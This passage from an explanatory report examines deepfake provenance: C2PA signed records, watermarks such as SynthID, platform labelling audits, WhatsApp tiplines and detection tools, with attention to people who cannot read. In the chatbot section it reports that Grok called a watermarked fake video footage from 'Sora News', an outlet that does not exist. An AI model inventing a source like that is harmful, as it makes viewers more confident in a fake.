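If someone then brightens the picture in a program that follows the standard, the program adds a new record that lists the earlier version as an ingredient. In any other program, the same edit breaks the match between hash and file. The checker can report that the file has changed, but not whether someone brightened a photo or swapped a face.

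C2PA says that a valid record doesn't make the content true, so old footage with a false caption can still have a valid record. The system also depends on companies keeping their keys secure. Nikon added signing to its Z6 III camera in August 2025, then suspended it after a security flaw and revoked every certificate, according to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026* (2026). The service was still off in early 2026.

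### A pattern in the picture or sound

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive changes that destroy a signed record. In a simplified, invented example, an AI tool makes each of 10,000 pixels one step brighter or darker, following a secret pattern that nobody would notice. The detector, which knows the pattern, measures how far each pixel is above or below the picture's average brightness, reverses the sign for pixels that the pattern should have darkened, and averages the results. The average is near zero for an unmarked picture and near one for a marked one.

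If brightness normally varies by about 20 steps from pixel to pixel, chance moves the average over 10,000 pixels by only about 0.2 (20 divided by the square root of 10,000), so a result of one is a clear sign of a watermark. If someone crops the picture to 400 pixels, chance moves the average by about one, and the detector can't distinguish a watermark from chance. Real watermarks are more sophisticated, but heavy cropping can defeat them too.

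Google adds a watermark, SynthID, to images that its tools generate, and since November 2025 people have been able to ask its chatbot, Gemini, whether a picture has it. *Good news on the AI slop front* (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2025) describes a test in which Gemini recognised all ten slightly edited screenshots of Google-made images. Gemini failed on a picture that a student had cropped heavily and distorted. SynthID also can't identify images from other companies' tools, so a negative answer doesn't show that a picture is genuine.

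The two methods can work together. A watermark can carry an identifying number, which software uses to find a copy of the lost record in an online store. Software can also search by fingerprint, a code that, unlike a hash, changes only slightly when the picture does. Because a fingerprint may match a different picture that looks similar, C2PA recommends that a person review the result. These steps are optional, and they work only if somebody has stored the record and the viewer's app looks for it.

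### From the AI tool to the loudspeaker

Suppose an AI-made flood video starts with a signed record and a watermark, and ends up as audio playing from a phone at a tea stall. The table shows what probably survives.

| What happens to the clip | Signed record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the file unchanged to a cheap phone | Survives, but the phone probably has no software to show it | Survives, with the same problem |
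| Someone posts it on a social platform, and another person saves it | Usually lost | Probably survives light compression |
| Someone sends it as an ordinary video in a messaging app | Probably lost or broken | Probably survives, though the tests here didn't cover this |
| Someone records the screen | Lost, because the phone makes a new file | Google's survived in screenshots of pictures; these tests didn't cover video |
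| Someone plays it aloud while another phone records the sound | Lost | The picture's mark is gone; these tests didn't cover marks in sound |

The best evidence concerns social platforms. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a digital marker to eight of them, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. All eight removed the marker, and only YouTube told viewers the video was synthetic, in a description they had to open.

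A platform can still read a clip's provenance record and label the clip before discarding the record, but often it doesn't. For an audit published in October 2025, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 items and again found inconsistent results, though LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything from OpenAI's tools. According to the IPTC, a news industry standards body, many of the failures arose because companies mark files in different ways. OpenAI and Google put the information in a C2PA record, while Meta uses an older kind of photo tag. LinkedIn read the record but not the tag, and Instagram seemed to read the tag but not the record. Pinterest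 read both but missed Google's more complex version of the record. These faults can be fixed, and C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had joined its steering committee in July 2026.

Evidence on messaging apps is much weaker. A blog post, *Which Apps Strip Photo Metadata* (2026), reports that WhatsApp treats a photo's metadata in three different ways depending on how the sender attaches the file. The post covers details such as location, not C2PA records. WhatsApp normally compresses pictures and videos, which changes the data, so the hash in a C2PA record would no longer match even if the record survived.

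People who make fakes can also avoid marks by choosing a tool that doesn't add them. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of those.

### What a missing mark means

An invented example shows how little a viewer can learn from a missing mark. Suppose 10,000 clips reach a district's phones, of which 200 are synthetic and 80 of those still have a readable mark. Another 800 are cheapfakes, so the ratio of synthetic clips to cheapfakes is close to that in BOOM's 2025 fact-checks. The last column shows the results if 180 synthetic clips kept their marks.

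| | All clips | Unmarked clips, if 80 keep marks | Unmarked clips, if 180 keep marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 9,920 | 9,820 |
| Synthetic | 200 (2%) | 120 (1.2%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| Synthetic or cheapfake | 1,000 (10%) | 920 (9.3%) | 820 (8.4%) |

If 80 marks survive, a clip without one has a 1.2% chance of being synthetic, compared with 2% for all clips. That difference is too small to change what a sensible person does. The presence of a mark is far more informative, since nearly every clip with one is AI-made.

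With better marking, a missing mark would be a good sign that AI didn't make the clip. Indian rules now require traceable metadata on permitted AI content, according to *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026). In the last column, only one unmarked clip in 500 is synthetic, but the chance that an unmarked clip is misleading barely changes, because the marks don't identify cheapfakes. During the 2025 Philippine election, 24 of the 35 altered items that one fact-checking project examined were low-tech edits, according to Vera Files.

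### Checks that need no reading

Software or an intermediary could still act on the marks that survive. Four ideas would spare the viewer from reading.

| Idea | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A phone that speaks a warning | Software that matches images and texts to known fakes | The warning itself, on WhatsApp |
| A platform that slows AI-made clips | Limits on recommending some AI content | Slowing clips in private chats |
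| A broadcaster that confirms its own recordings | Tools for signing files, and stations that answer rumours on air | Routine spoken confirmation based on signatures |
| A tipline that answers by voice note | Tiplines that take messages and reply in the chat | Voice replies to every user who wants one |

A phone could warn about any fake that fact-checkers have already identified, including cheapfakes. It would compare each incoming picture with a stored list of fingerprints, so the message would never leave the phone. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) estimates that this could detect up to 40% of the shares of potential misinformation in public WhatsApp groups. That figure is a ceiling because it assumes that fact-checkers respond quickly and choose the right items. It is also based on pictures and texts, not voice notes.

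The warning would also have to be spoken in the user's language, when the user can act on it. A person who can't read probably won't choose and install software that gives such warnings, so it would have to come with the phone or with WhatsApp.

Platforms have begun to limit the spread of AI-made content, though mainly to reduce low-quality posts. In July 2026 LinkedIn introduced software that recommends such posts less, and since August Snapchat has not recommended wholly AI-made videos in its Spotlight feed, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. Viewers don't need to know about these measures. But if platforms slowed only clips with readable marks, they would penalise people who leave the marks on. The videos with an AI health presenter that women in Delhi watched would spread more slowly, while a fraudster who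 removed the provenance record by recording the screen would avoid the penalty.

Broadcasters can use signing for the opposite purpose, to prove that a recording is genuine. The IPTC has guidance for publishers that want to attach their identity to their files. A minister's office could sign a statement and send the original file to a radio station, whose staff would check the signature and then tell listeners that the statement is real. The listeners would hear only a presenter they know. The station could also check its own archive, without any signature, and tell listeners that it never broadcast a clip that uses its presenter's voice.

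People can question a chatbot aloud without having to read, but chatbots don't reliably identify fake videos. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested several on fake videos from OpenAI's Sora. ChatGPT, which OpenAI also makes, missed 92% of the videos once the visible watermark was gone. Even with the watermark intact, Grok failed on 30% and ChatGPT on 7.5%, while Gemini identified them all. Grok treated one marked clip as footage from "Sora News", an outlet that doesn't exist, which could make a viewer more confident in the fake.

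### What tiplines catch

Tipline software compares each incoming message with those fact-checkers have already examined. If it finds a match, it immediately sends back the earlier verdict. Otherwise, the message joins a queue for a person to investigate. Forwarding a message requires little reading once someone has saved the tipline's number, although some tiplines use written menus.

The best evidence on what tiplines receive comes from India's 2019 general election. The tipline that Kazemi and colleagues studied took in 157,995 messages in four months. They compared these with messages from more than 5,000 public political WhatsApp groups. The tipline had received 67% of the images shared more than 100 times in the groups, and 23% of the texts shared that often. Published fact-checks matched only 10% of the widely shared texts.

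The tipline also received about 80% of the most-shared tenth of images in the public groups before they appeared there. Only a quarter of the distinct images that users sent in matched one in those groups, so people were probably also forwarding material from private chats.

These figures show that a tipline can reveal what is circulating, but not that it protects people. The data didn't include the fact-checkers' replies, and the researchers knew nothing about the users, including whether they could read. More than 40% of the images were newspaper pages or other pictures with text. The analysis covered images, texts and links, so it can't show whether users would report a cloned voice note as readily. The study also predates convincing and widely available AI fakes.

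Tiplines answer new questions slowly. Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, studied 580 text messages that fact-checkers handled during the 2021 state elections. Answers took about two days on average in English, three in Hindi and slightly longer in Telugu. In the 2019 data, half the submissions about a typical claim arrived within five hours. Most people who ask about a new rumour will therefore wait days, which is too long for a parent who has just received a plea for money.

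In 384 of the 580 cases (66%), people got no verdict because the message was outside the tipline's scope or the fact-checkers lacked the information to judge it. One user wrote, "Somebody please talk to me, the matter is serious." People who struggle with written instructions may well send more messages of this kind, because they can't easily find out what the service is for. A short recorded greeting could explain it.

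India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit runs a tipline for audio and video that AI may have made. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checkers and others, set it up with Meta's support, according to Meta's *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024). It opened in March 2024, weeks before the general election. The unit's head, Pamposh Raina, describes the procedure in *Year of elections*. A bot receives the file and offers short videos in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu on spotting fakes. Staff review the file and run it through several detection tools. If at least three tools indicate AI, staff send the file to forensic experts, then publish a report and send it to the person who asked.

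By mid-2024 the unit had reviewed hundreds of different files, most of them videos. They mainly targeted politicians, business people, actors and news presenters, and some of the files promoted financial scams. The unit also alerted ElevenLabs, a voice software company, which then banned several users who had misused its tools. Raina doesn't report how long users waited for answers, how many could read, or whether they believed the answers.

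The unit establishes whether AI made a recording. Its partners, which were 12 media organisations when Raina was writing, check whether the claim in the recording is true. The unit adds their fact-checks to its replies, since a person who asks about a clip needs both answers.

For someone who can't read the report, the unit or a partner could add a 20-second voice note that opens with the verdict. Africa Check has already sent spoken fact-checks over WhatsApp, so this needs no new technology. Mohamed notes that in Sudan, fact-checks reach far fewer people than the deepfakes they correct, so the user could forward the reply to the group where the fake appeared. A community health worker or radio presenter could send in clips for people who have no phone.

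### Detection tools and false alarms

When a clip has no mark, fact-checkers have to use software that looks for traces of AI in the picture or sound. Tattle, an Indian group that prepared the DAU's data for release, reports in *What is the DAU* (2026) that these tools can contradict one another on the same file. Raina writes that they perform worst on audio, particularly when someone has mixed in music or background noise. Yet ten of the 11 deepfakes in the Philippine fact-checks had manipulated audio.

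Language adds to the difficulty. *Audio Spoof Detection for Indian setting* (Singh, 2025) says that fact-checkers in India find audio fakes a more urgent problem than visual ones, and that researchers have less data on Indian languages than on English. In Mazhar's *When Reality is Manufactured*, Ayesha Ashfaq of the University of the Punjab in Pakistan calls fact-checking software "largely ineffective" in Urdu, Punjabi, Pashto and Balochi. Fayyaz Hussain of Geo Fact Check adds that there is often no original recording to compare with a suspect voice. These are professionals' judgments, not measured error rates, so they don't show how much worse the tools do in Pashto than in English.

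Several projects are trying to improve the detection of fake audio. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit added a specialised audio detector in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Aurigin.ai integration to boost audio analysis for deepfake detection collaboration*. Prokerala's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Indian government is funding 13 projects, including one to detect cloned voices in real time. Munir and colleagues' collection of fake Urdu speech should help with detection in that language.

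Even a fairly accurate tool could give mostly false warnings if it scanned every message. Suppose it catches 90% of synthetic clips and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among the 9,920 unmarked clips in the earlier example, it would catch 108 of the 120 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 490 others, so more than four in five warnings would be false. If a phone spoke all those warnings, its owner would learn to ignore them or to distrust real recordings.

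The same tool is much more useful at a tipline, because people send in clips they already doubt. If 30 of every 100 submissions are synthetic, it catches 27 and wrongly flags three or four real ones. Requiring three tools to agree reduces false alarms further. If their errors were independent, all three would wrongly flag only about one in 8,000 real clips, while still catching 73% of synthetic ones. But their errors are probably related, since three tools trained on little Pashto speech may all misjudge the same noisy recording. This is a good reason for the unit to bring in human experts.

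### Private messages and old phones

Checking a private message can expose the people in it, as Kazemi and colleagues warn. Someone who forwards a suspicious family voice note to a tipline also hands over relatives' voices and perhaps their names. Matching the message on the phone avoids this risk, as long as the phone doesn't report what it finds. Similarly, an app that checks watermarks can send the whole file to a checking service, or it can read the mark on the phone and send only its number. Reading the mark on the phone is better for people who can't read a consent notice.

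Signed records could also make poorer people less believable. Suppose a villager uses a ten-year-old phone to film a policeman taking a bribe, and the police reply with a signed video from a new camera. The villager's clip is genuine but has no signed record. If courts, journalists or neighbours come to expect one, the policeman can cite its absence to claim that AI made the clip, another case of the liar's dividend. No study reviewed here tested whether people reason this way.

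A missing provenance record is not currently good evidence that an image is fake. Between May and July 2026, the IPTC examined 6,845 images from websites that included news outlets in Nepal, Chad and Mauritania. Only 15 of them, or 0.22%, had a C2PA record, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, so a valid record often indicates that an image came from an AI company rather than a camera.

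The risk of doubting a genuine clip because it has no provenance record will grow if signing becomes common on expensive phones first. A tipline or radio station can reduce this risk by treating a missing record as no evidence either way. Its staff can check a villager's clip by asking who filmed it, who else was there and whether the place matches the claim.
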